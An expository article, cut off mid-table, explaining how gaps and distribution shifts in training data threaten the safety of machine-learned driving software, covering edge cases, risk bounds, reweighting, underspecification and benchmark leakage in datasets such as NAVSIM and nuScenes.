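# Unrepresentative training data as a safety risk for machine learning in road traffic

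## How driving software learns from examples

Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle with little or no help from a driver. Engineers used to write much of this behaviour by hand, but the software now learns most of it from recorded examples, such as labelled camera images and logs of people driving. It is reliable only to the extent that those examples resemble the roads where it is used.

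*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Koopman, illustrates the difficulty with two street scenes. In one, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. In the other, a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, and any decent data set has plenty of each. The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Possible clues are a high-visibility vest, a pole whose base rests on the road surface, or a construction site, though the site may be round the corner. A detailed map might also help, if one exists and is up to date.

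Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses "edge case" for anything under-represented in the training data, even if people find it common. By that definition, a new combination of ordinary things can be an edge case as easily as an exotic object can, and there are a great many such combinations.

### From sensor readings to a path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, which splits driving into stages. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw readings, and a localisation step works out where the car is. Perception uses the readings to identify which objects are present, where they are, how fast they move, and which surface is drivable. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses those forecasts to pick a safe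 and comfortable path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

Even if perception identified every object correctly, the car could still pull away from the road worker's sign too early. If the description sent to the planner has entries for "stop sign" and "pedestrian" but none for "pedestrian operating the sign", the planner receives the same description for both scenes. In early systems, a programmer chose the entries. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no such list of variables is enough for good driving, which is one reason developers now let training determine much of the description as well.

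### Fitting a model to examples

The basic method is supervised learning, in which each example pairs an input, such as a camera image, with the correct answer, called the label. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the label (the loss), and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual aim as finding the weights that give the smallest total loss over all the examples.

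To train software for perception, people or labelling software mark the cars, pedestrians and signs in each image. To train it for driving, imitation learning uses recordings of human drivers, where the input is what the cameras captured and the label is what the driver then did with the wheel and pedals. This method needs little manual labelling, and Nebot and Berrio Perez credit it with the natural feel of such systems, since the model learns the unwritten conventions of human driving. The model also learns the drivers' biases, and it has little to copy in unusual situations, because there are few recordings of them and the drivers do not all respond in the same way.

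Many developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model drives, typically in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for outcomes such as wide safety margins and smooth changes of speed. People still choose the rewards and build the simulated streets, so the model still depends on human choices. The sources of examples have also changed. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings.

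Before training, developers divide the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the model's weights on the training set, then use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to guide choices such as its size or the length of training. They do not use the test set until the end. Separate sets are needed because a model can memorise its training examples, and because picking the version with the best validation score makes that score too optimistic. The test score is a fair estimate of how often the model will err on new examples of the same kind.

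Much depends on what "of the same kind" means. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard assumption that all examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. For driving, a fixed distribution would mean that the training set, the test set and the situations the vehicle meets during its years in service are all drawn from the same mix of situations, in the same proportions. Independence would mean that knowing one example gives no further information about the next.

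Consecutive frames of driving video are nearly identical, so a model learns much less from a million frames recorded in one afternoon than from a million separate scenes. A developer who randomly divides those frames between the training and test sets will test the model on near-duplicates of its training data. Splitting the data by whole drives, or by city, largely prevents this.

It is hard to ensure that driving software meets the same mix of situations in service as in training. The training distribution is the mix of situations in the learning examples, including how often each occurs. It depends on where the recording cars went and which recordings the company kept. The deployment distribution is the mix that the vehicle meets in service, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A test set taken from the same recordings as the training set will not reveal such a shift,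 because the same situations are missing from both.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. From a series of independent tosses, one can estimate the coin's bias with a reliable margin of error. If somebody may swap the coin between tosses, or if an outcome other than heads or tails becomes possible, one can hardly say how uncertain the next prediction is.

### Separate modules and end-to-end models

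A developer can build the stages separately or train the whole chain at once. In a modular system, perception, prediction and planning are separate components with readable outputs, so engineers can debug and replace them one at a time. Modular systems can mix learned and hand-written components. Grigorescu and colleagues give the example of a learned object detector that feeds a classical path-search algorithm.

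An end-to-end driving model is a single learned model that maps sensor input to a driving path or to controls. Developers don't specify its intermediate representation of the input; the model learns whichever one helps produce the final output. The chip maker Nvidia showed in 2016 that a network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway settings. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the idea's revival in the 2020s to the millions of hours of driving recorded by large fleets.

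In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network that takes in camera images and operates the controls. Version 15 was reaching early-access users in November 2026, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, concedes that the old modular code was much easier to debug, but says his team found it very hard to write human value judgements as rules. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) names Wayve and Waabi as other developers of end-to-end systems. Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement in September 2026 to put Wayve's software into its cars within two years, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026).

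Mercedes-Benz also works with Nvidia, whose current design runs a classical stack alongside a newer reasoning model. Each proposes a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored feature in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special from the Japanese publisher Nikkei.

Waymo's system is harder to classify. One component quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar readings into a set of objects. Another, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets scenes that require general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third combines their outputs and generates the path. During training, the error signal passes back through all three, so the system is end-to-end in the sense preferred by Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who uses the term for a training method, regardless of the number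 of components.

The intermediate outputs remain readable, however, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this layer as non-negotiable for driverless service. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than either side admits, noting that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which Wayve has published little.

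The design of driving software affects how easily engineers can find gaps in its training data. If the software has separate stages with readable outputs, engineers can check whether the perception stage detected each sign, pole and person in a scene. If a single network replaces these stages, they may first notice that a kind of example is missing when the network chooses a wrong path, with no record of where the error arose. Combining the stages does not by itself fill gaps in the training data.

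### The operational design domain

Developers can also limit where and when the software drives. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, roads, weather, times) in which its developer intends it to work. Waymo opened its service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025 inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map, and widened the area as it confirmed from operating data that the cars could handle local traffic. Tesla's supervised product for private owners instead relies on the driver, who remains responsible and must be ready to take over at once, even though the car can drive the entire trip.

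An operational design domain describes the intended operating conditions in broad terms, such as "these streets, in daylight", without listing the situations that can arise there. A road worker with a hand-held sign may turn up anywhere inside the geofence, whether or not the training data included enough such workers.

### What "safe" means when the data are incomplete

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) adopt Möller and Hansson's general engineering definition of safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome is harmful only if its severity passes some threshold, and people set that threshold differently in different settings. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles and only tens in commercial aircraft. Risk is the expected severity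 of harmful outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including ignorance of those probabilities, and more information could in principle remove it.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the examples. This lowers risk if the examples are representative, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about whether they are. The loss is also an abstract distance between output and label, so unless a developer weights the errors, mistaking a van for a lorry can count for as much as overlooking a child.

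Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate the point with a car in autopilot mode that failed to brake for a truck. The truck was tall and white, the sky behind it was bright, and the vehicles were in unusual positions across the road. The driver's death in the crash was the first known in over 130 million miles of automated driving. The good average over those miles did not measure the risk from that combination of conditions.

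Some uncertainty remains no matter how much data a model learns from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the second. Whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out in the next second is partly like the coin toss, so even an excellent model can offer only a probability. A lowered stop paddle is more like the Swahili word, because it has a meaning that a model could learn from the right examples.

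The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the information available to the software. If a parked car hides the base of the pole, a camera image may fit both of Koopman's scenes, and a million more images from the same angle would not distinguish them. A second viewpoint or a good map might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that, in general, adding a new kind of measurement can make irreducible uncertainty reducible, but fitting the larger model then takes more data.

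Distinguishing ignorance from pure chance is useful because some responses work much better against ignorance. A car can usually slow down, wait or ask for help, and its developer can collect the missing examples. Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, and the source of the doubt may indeed be irrelevant if the car is forced to decide.

Road traffic is an unusually hard setting for learning from examples. A company that selects web advertisements can train on billions of examples, test changes on live users and judge its results by the average over millions of clicks, and a single mistake does little harm. Software that scores loan applications makes weightier decisions, but it deals with only a few possible outcomes, and a clerk can review an unusual application. A car's surroundings are much less predictable. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider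 it nearly impossible even to list the possible outcomes for machines of this type, and they expect training samples to fall short of even mild coverage (the share of situations that the data represent).

Dolgov says milliseconds matter when an object appears from behind a parked car, and Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control. Nobody can examine an unusual case by hand that quickly. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider only devices like the dead man's switch on a train feasible, which bring the machine to a reasonable stop. On a busy road, however, a sudden stop can itself cause a collision.

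## What a training sample leaves uncertain

A detector that classifies each encounter on the road by whether something is in the car's path might be wrong in 0.29% of the encounters in its test set, but its error rate on the road may be quite different.

### True risk and empirical risk

Let X be the input, Y the correct response and h the model, and let L(h(X), Y) be the loss on one encounter. Statisticians define the true risk of the model as its expected loss:

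R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The expectation E averages over all possible encounters in proportion to their probability. This meaning of "risk" is wider than the safety engineer's, since it includes trivial losses as well as harmful ones. Nobody knows the probabilities, so training minimises the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over m recorded examples:

R̂(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

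If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, both quantities are simply error rates.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) cites the classical justification for this substitution, which is that the empirical risk converges to the true risk as m grows. With 100,000 independent test encounters, the detector's 0.29% has a standard error of only about 0.017 percentage points. But Varshney and Alemzadeh identify three gaps that remain when safety is at stake.

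One uncertainty is distribution shift, meaning that the situations a system meets on the road may follow a different distribution from its training examples. The developer may be unable to find out which distribution the examples came from, and then cannot apply the standard corrections.

Even a sample from the right distribution can leave large regions of the input space empty. A situation with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing among a million independent examples. In an empty region, the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its design and training, such as a preference for smooth functions. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this problem when predicting which IBM employees would resign. If the records contain a single Australian who has gone 17 years without promotion, and nobody similar, any prediction about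 that person comes from the inductive bias. They had people examine such cases by hand.

The last gap is between the average harm over the finite number of encounters a vehicle meets and the true risk, which is an average over infinitely many. Suppose one encounter in a million causes a million units of harm and the rest cause none, so that the true risk is one unit per encounter. Over 100,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance of no harm and a nearly 10% chance of an average of ten or more units per encounter. This gap is mostly due to chance, and more training data would not remove it, though Varshney and Alemzadeh class it as uncertainty too. A larger fleet brings the fleet's average closer to the true risk without changing the odds for any one passenger. Varshney illustrates the practical consequence with a diagnostic model, whose maximum error matters more than its average error if doctors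 will use it on only a handful of patients.

### A service with more night driving

Suppose 90% of the detector's training and test data come from daytime and 10% from night. It errs in 0.1% of day encounters and 2% of night encounters, which gives the test error of 0.29%. The company then launches a service in which 40% of encounters happen at night.

| Mix of encounters | Day | Night | Absent from training | Overall error |
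|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.29% |
| Service with more night driving | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.86% |
| The same, with a new kind of encounter | 59.7% | 39.8% | 0.5% | 0.86% to 1.36% |

In the second row the error is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, about three times the test result, although the detector's error rate in each condition is unchanged. Anyone who knows the new share of night driving can calculate this before launch, so the company can decide whether to accept, reduce or refuse the extra risk. A bigger test set with the old mix would only have measured the error under that mix more precisely.

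In the third row, 0.5% of encounters are of a kind absent from the training and test data. The familiar encounters still contribute about 0.86 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The new kind adds nothing if the detector handles it perfectly and 0.5 points if the detector fails every time, so the overall rate is between about 0.86% and 1.36%. The existing test results cannot narrow that range. This uncertainty is epistemic, and it would be greater in practice because the company would not know the 0.5% figure either.

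*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single probability cannot express such ignorance. An analyst with no information might assume that the detector fails on half of the new encounters and so report an overall error of 1.11%, which would look identical to a measured 1.11%. The paper compares the problem to drawing a card from an unknown deck, where giving the ace of spades a 1-in-52 chance assumes that the deck is complete. It proposes that models output intervals or sets of probability distributions instead. It acknowledges that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place probabilities on probabilities, can also represent this ignorance, though they require a lot of computation. Either approach would work for the launch decision, provided that the company reports the range as well as the midpoint.

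### Which part of the distribution changes

An increase in night driving is a covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts this with two other kinds of shift.

In a label shift, the frequencies of the correct answers change, but the kinds of input that go with each answer stay the same. For example, a dim shape at the kerb might appear in 20% of scenes with a pedestrian and 2% of scenes without one. If 5% of all scenes contain a pedestrian, a scene with the shape has about a 34% chance of containing one. Near a school, where perhaps 20% of scenes contain a pedestrian, that chance rises to about 71%. A model that has learned the old frequencies will underestimate the danger there, even though pedestrians look the same.

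In a concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in Europe they generally may not, so the same camera image calls for different behaviour. Adding the car's location to the input would turn much of this shift into a covariate shift, because the model could then learn a separate rule for each place.

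These names describe assumptions about what stays the same. Zhao considers naming a shift without checking that the assumption holds the most common mistake in the field. The calculation for the night-time service kept the detector's error rate at 2% of night encounters. If the training recordings came from lit avenues and the new service includes unlit lanes, that figure no longer holds, and "night" is too broad a category for the calculation.

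### Reweighting the examples

If only the input frequencies have changed, a developer can correct for the change without collecting new labels. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in training, q(x) its probability in service, and ℓ(x) the model's expected loss in that situation. The risk in service is the sum of q(x) × ℓ(x) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

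Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x). *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this method, called importance weighting, to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In the night-time service, each night example gets a weight of 40/10 = 4 and each day example a weight of 60/90 = 0.67. The weighted test error is then 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4 × 2% = 0.86%, which matches the expected error in the service. With the same weights in training, an error at night counts six times as much as an error by day.

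The correction makes the data less informative. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 examples with these weights carry about as much information as 5,000 unweighted ones. The loss of information grows quickly as situations get rarer. If snow makes up one in 10,000 training examples and one in 100 service encounters, each snowy example gets a weight of 100, and a set of 20,000 examples will contain about two of them. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that the resulting model can depend heavily on a few examples, or even one.

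*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the common compromise of raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In the example, taking square roots changes the weights to 2 and 0.82 and raises the effective sample from 50% to 87% of the data. But the estimated error, after rescaling, is 0.51% instead of the true 0.86%. In *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) weight both the training and the test examples, which avoids some of the extreme weights.

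Importance weighting doesn't help where p(x) is zero, because the formula would divide by zero and there is no example to weight. For the service with the new kind of encounter, it gives 0.86% and leaves out the remaining 0.5% of encounters without any warning. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) relaxes the usual assumption that the weights have a known upper limit, but its ratio still exists only if the training distribution gives every service situation a nonzero probability.

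Zhao proves that no method can fill the gap from the training data alone. Two worlds could produce identical training records even though an unfamiliar object in the road is a harmless plastic bag in one and a block of concrete in the other. A learner given only those records must produce the same model in both worlds, so the model's answer is wrong in at least one. To do better, the developer needs either new information or a justified assumption linking the unfamiliar object to familiar ones. However, the proof is about wrong answers, and a car can slow down without identifying the object.

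### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a more general guarantee, which does not assume that the correct responses stay the same. For two-way decisions like the detector's, and leaving aside a term for sampling error, their bound is

service error ≤ training error + ½d + λ

Here the training error is the model's error rate on the training distribution, which an ordinary test set estimates well.

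The divergence d measures how different the training and service inputs are for this type of model. Two models that the training procedure could have produced may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. Calculating it requires recordings from both settings but no labels. An exact calculation is usually intractable, so developers approximate d by training a classifier to distinguish the two sets of recordings. The more accurately the classifier does this, the larger the divergence.

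The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and service error that any single model of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no such model does well in both settings, so training on the old data cannot be expected to produce a good model for the new setting.

The proof compares the trained model with that best joint model. In service, the trained model's error rate is at most the joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate can be at most ½d higher in service than in training. In training, the two disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their training error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

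The bound is more useful for locating a problem than for predicting an accident rate, because it is very loose. Suppose two possible detectors disagree on every night encounter and on no day encounter. They then disagree on 10% of training inputs and 40% of service inputs, so ½d is 30 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error above 30%, while the actual error is 0.86%.

Nobody can measure λ before deployment, because it depends on the correct responses in service. Supervised test drives can supply some labelled examples from the new streets, but these may lack the same rare situations that the original data lacks. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives examples of classifiers that fail in the new setting despite a low divergence, so a small d is not reassuring by itself. These failures are consistent with the bound, since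 λ can be large even when d is small. Zhao makes a related point about training methods that force the internal representations of two settings to look alike. Such methods can lower d while raising λ if the settings call for different responses.

### Newer guarantees and their limits

Recent theory has tightened this bound without removing λ. For the most accurate model that training can produce, the older guarantee has three terms: the smallest achievable training error, λ and a measure of divergence. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the first term by changing the goal of training. His criterion requires the model to disagree with each candidate rule on service inputs no more often than that rule errs in training, plus a small margin. Checking this needs no service labels. With the best joint model as the candidate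 rule, the criterion limits the trained model's service error to λ plus the margin. A model that meets a similar criterion on the training data alone satisfies the older guarantee without its first term.

For the detector, the reduction would be at most 0.29 percentage points. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that estimating it generally requires test labels. He adds that reweighting the training data to reduce the divergence can increase λ without limit.

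In a second line of work, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from a new setting. It must either produce a model with a guaranteed bound on its error or reject the new data, and it must accept if the two distributions are the same. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates rejecting a whole data set to abstaining on single inputs.

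This would be useful to a company about to enter a new city, but the guarantee still contains λ. If a city changes its traffic law while its streets look the same, the learner has no basis in the inputs for rejecting, and may accept a model that now breaks the law. The computations are also far from practical for driving. Even under idealised conditions, and for models that separate two classes with a flat boundary, the known running time grows roughly as the number of input variables raised to the power 1/ε², where ε is the permitted excess error. If ε is 10%, the exponent is on the order of 100.

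In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) make no assumptions about how the old and new settings relate. They were motivated by diagnostic tools developed at large hospitals for use in rural clinics, but the argument applies equally to software trained in several cities and sent to another. Without such assumptions, an absolute guarantee is impossible, because the training cities might all be alike and the new one different. Instead, they keep every candidate rule whose error is acceptably low in each training city, and require the learner to do nearly as well in the new city as the worst of these rules does there. This guarantee is strong if the training cities were informative enough that all the remaining rules do well in the new city, and vacuous otherwise.

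They also find that far less data is needed in the worst case if the surviving rules are allowed to fail in a small share of the training settings, such as 1%. This concession is reasonable when some hospitals have faulty records. It is harder to accept for road safety, because the city where a rule fails may be the only one with trams.

### Equal test scores, different models

The range from 0.86% to 1.36% describes what an analyst knows about one detector. Training the same detector twice can also put it at two different points in that range.

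*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with nearly equal test scores. In the paper's simple epidemic model, early case numbers determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Many pairs of values give the same growth rate and fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

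To look for the same effect in image recognition, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the altered images. The spread depends on the type of change. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, it was only about twice as large as on comparable ordinary images.

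Starting from a network already trained on a much larger collection raised the scores but did not remove the problem. Another experiment used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their results varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

These networks are old and their percentages are weak evidence about current driving software, but the mechanism does not depend on their age. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) describes its extreme form, a data set in which two cues always occur together. Suppose every road worker who holds a stop sign in the training data also wears a high-visibility vest. A model that relies on the vest and one that relies on the sign's loose pole will then score equally well in training and in testing. The data gives no basis for choosing between them, yet they will behave differently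 when a worker has taken the vest off.

When the training data favour the wrong cue, identically trained models should share the same defect, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. With underspecification, some of the models may be fine, so a developer can choose among them by running extra tests aimed at the behaviour in question. For the same reason, a retrained version of driving software may have different weaknesses from the version it replaces, even if its test score is unchanged.

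### A reserve against the worst case

Bridge engineers allow for uncertain loads by building in a reserve of strength. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose an equivalent for learning. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, such as the share of night driving. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of model h under that value, and B(θ) the risk of the best model one could choose if θ were known. The developer then picks the model that minimises

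max over θ of [R(h, θ) − B(θ)]

or the corresponding maximum of the ratio R(h, θ)/B(θ). The difference is known as regret, and choosing the model whose worst case is least bad is a minimax rule.

Suppose a second detector errs in 0.3% of day encounters and 1% of night encounters, and the share of night driving may be anywhere from 10% to 40%. At 10% night driving, the original detector is better, with an error rate of 0.29% against 0.37%. At 40%, the second is better, with 0.58% against 0.86%. Choosing the original could therefore raise the error rate by up to 0.28 percentage points compared with the better choice, while choosing the second could raise it by at most 0.08 points. The minimax regret rule picks the second detector because its largest possible increase is smaller, whereas ordinary training on the old data would have picked the original.

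Many methods minimise the greatest risk instead of the greatest regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A model must estimate an average using either 0.3 or 0.6, and it faces two settings, one where the value is always 0.1 and one where it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Minimising the greatest risk selects 0.6, because the loss in the second setting is large for either estimate and slightly smaller for 0.6. But 0.6 has a greatest regret of 0.21, while 0.3 has a greatest regret of 0.03. In driving, a dense-fog setting in which every model does badly could dominate the choice in the same way. The paper also gives a case where minimising the greatest risk makes the more sensible choice, so neither rule is always preferable.

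Both rules protect only against the possibilities on the developer's list. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee requires a limit on the ratio between service and training probabilities and weakens as that limit rises, but the ratio has no limit for an encounter absent from training. Zhao similarly points out that methods that minimise the error of the worst group in the data cannot protect a group with no examples. Adding "some unknown kind of encounter" to the list does not help much either. If every detector might fail on all such encounters, each one's worst case rises by the same half point and the ranking does not change.

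### Counting harm instead of errors

So far every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that braking needlessly causes one unit of harm and failing to react to a pedestrian causes 10,000. Two detectors each err 86 times in 10,000 encounters. The first brakes needlessly all 86 times, causing 86 units of harm. The second brakes needlessly 85 times and fails to react to a pedestrian once, causing 10,085 units.

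Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the harm an error does to people may also depend on the situation. Missing an obstacle on a motorway, for example, can do more harm than missing it at walking pace. A developer can add the situation to the loss function, which corrects the average for known situations, but somebody still has to assign a value to the harm of each outcome.

Weighting errors by severity can also widen the detector's range of 0.86% to 1.36%. If an error in an unfamiliar encounter does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the expected harm per 100 encounters equals that of between 0.86 and about 51 ordinary errors. Nearly all of that range comes from the half per cent of encounters without data. Driving more slowly could reduce the harm of each such error from 100 times that of an ordinary error to, say, 5 times, which would lower the upper end to about 3.4 without any new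 training examples. The car would have to either recognise unfamiliar encounters in time or drive more slowly everywhere.

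## How road conditions come to differ from the training data

A car can meet situations that its training data don't cover for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Engineers at Bosch, the German automotive supplier, include these reasons in a list of safety concerns about neural networks, which has grown from nine entries to fourteen. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch et al., 2024) defines a safety concern as the source of a weakness that particular circumstances on the road can activate. Six of the fourteen relate to whether the data are representative.

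Nobody can fully specify an operational design domain, because even a complete list of an intersection's lanes, lights, signs and road users would leave out the illumination and texture of every surface, which also affect a camera image. Coverage is insufficient because any set of recordings is finite and can miss rare events with severe outcomes, which can matter as much as frequent mild ones. The world also changes after the recordings are made. Data bias comes partly from traffic itself, in which wheelchair users are few, and partly from developers' choices, such as where to record. Domain mismatch arises when the recordings differ from the vehicle's input in service, for example because they come from another region, another camera or a simulator.

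Leakage between the training and test sets hides these gaps. Splitting the data by whole drives keeps near-identical frames from ending up in both sets, but the test score can still be too good if drives in the two sets follow the same streets.

### Coverage for a particular task

The size of a data set, usually given in hours driven or images collected, does not show whether it covers a given task. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023) checked six public data sets against the needs of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. A car braking from 130 km/h at 7 m/s² travels about 93 metres before it stops, even with no reaction delay, so its detector must recognise a stationary obstacle at that distance.

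KITTI, ONCE and the Waymo Open Dataset contained no labelled vehicles or pedestrians that far away. Audi's A2D2 had four vehicles, Lyft's data set had 1,574 vehicles and 55 pedestrians, and nuScenes had 2,464 vehicles but only six pedestrians. Equipment and labelling explain some of this shortage. The lidar in the Waymo data reaches only 75 metres, and a more distant car can appear in the image without a label. Four of the six sets also cover only urban areas, where the same calculation gives a braking distance of 14 metres. Recordings that are adequate for city streets can therefore be nearly useless for a motorway.

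### Test scenes on familiar streets

NAVSIM is a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models. A model receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds, and the benchmark scores the plan out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

To measure the effect, they redrew the data sets so that each district belongs to only one. They trained each model once on the old training set and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes. Neither training set contained these scenes, but the old one could include another drive through the same street.

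| Model | Score, old training set | Score, separate districts | Loss where an old training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The three models with sensors lose 3.4 to 6.1 points overall, mostly in places that a drive in the old training set had passed. Elsewhere, the old training set gives them no advantage. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points indicates how much the different mix of scenes contributes. The averages do not show the increase in outright failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%.

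Two of the models also draw a map of their surroundings. After training on the old set, they drew road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road. In some places they left out drivable surface that was visible to the cameras but missing from the reference map, so they had memorised the labelling errors too. Part of the drop in map accuracy on new streets therefore occurs because the models can no longer rely on memorised labels, not because they perceive those streets less well.

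Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced DrivoR's live camera images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. The model also received the car's current motion and navigation command. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras, even though the stored features could not contain the current traffic. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a model reacts to other road users. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with longer routes and staged conflicts, the same substitution cut the success rate from 30.5% to 9.5%.

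The two teams disagree about how much memorised places matter. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7 on a harder version of NAVSIM. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, and both models lost nearly 11 points there but less than one point in the other cities. The teams tested different models, and the harder version of NAVSIM adds artificial views from positions off the recorded path. It is still unclear whether memorised places raise scores on such views.

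nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore, has a similar overlap of about 85%. With separate districts, the collision rate of a model called SparseDrive rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The two figures come from different test scenes, however, so harder streets may account for some of the increase.

### Car detectors in another country

Researchers measured how a new country affects single components before they measured how it affects complete driving models. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied a detector that finds cars in lidar data and draws a three-dimensional box around each. The German data, KITTI, came from the Karlsruhe area in clear daytime weather. The Waymo data came from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The table gives the detector's average precision for nearby cars in clear view. This score rewards finding cars without false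 alarms.

| Training | Germany to US | US to Germany |
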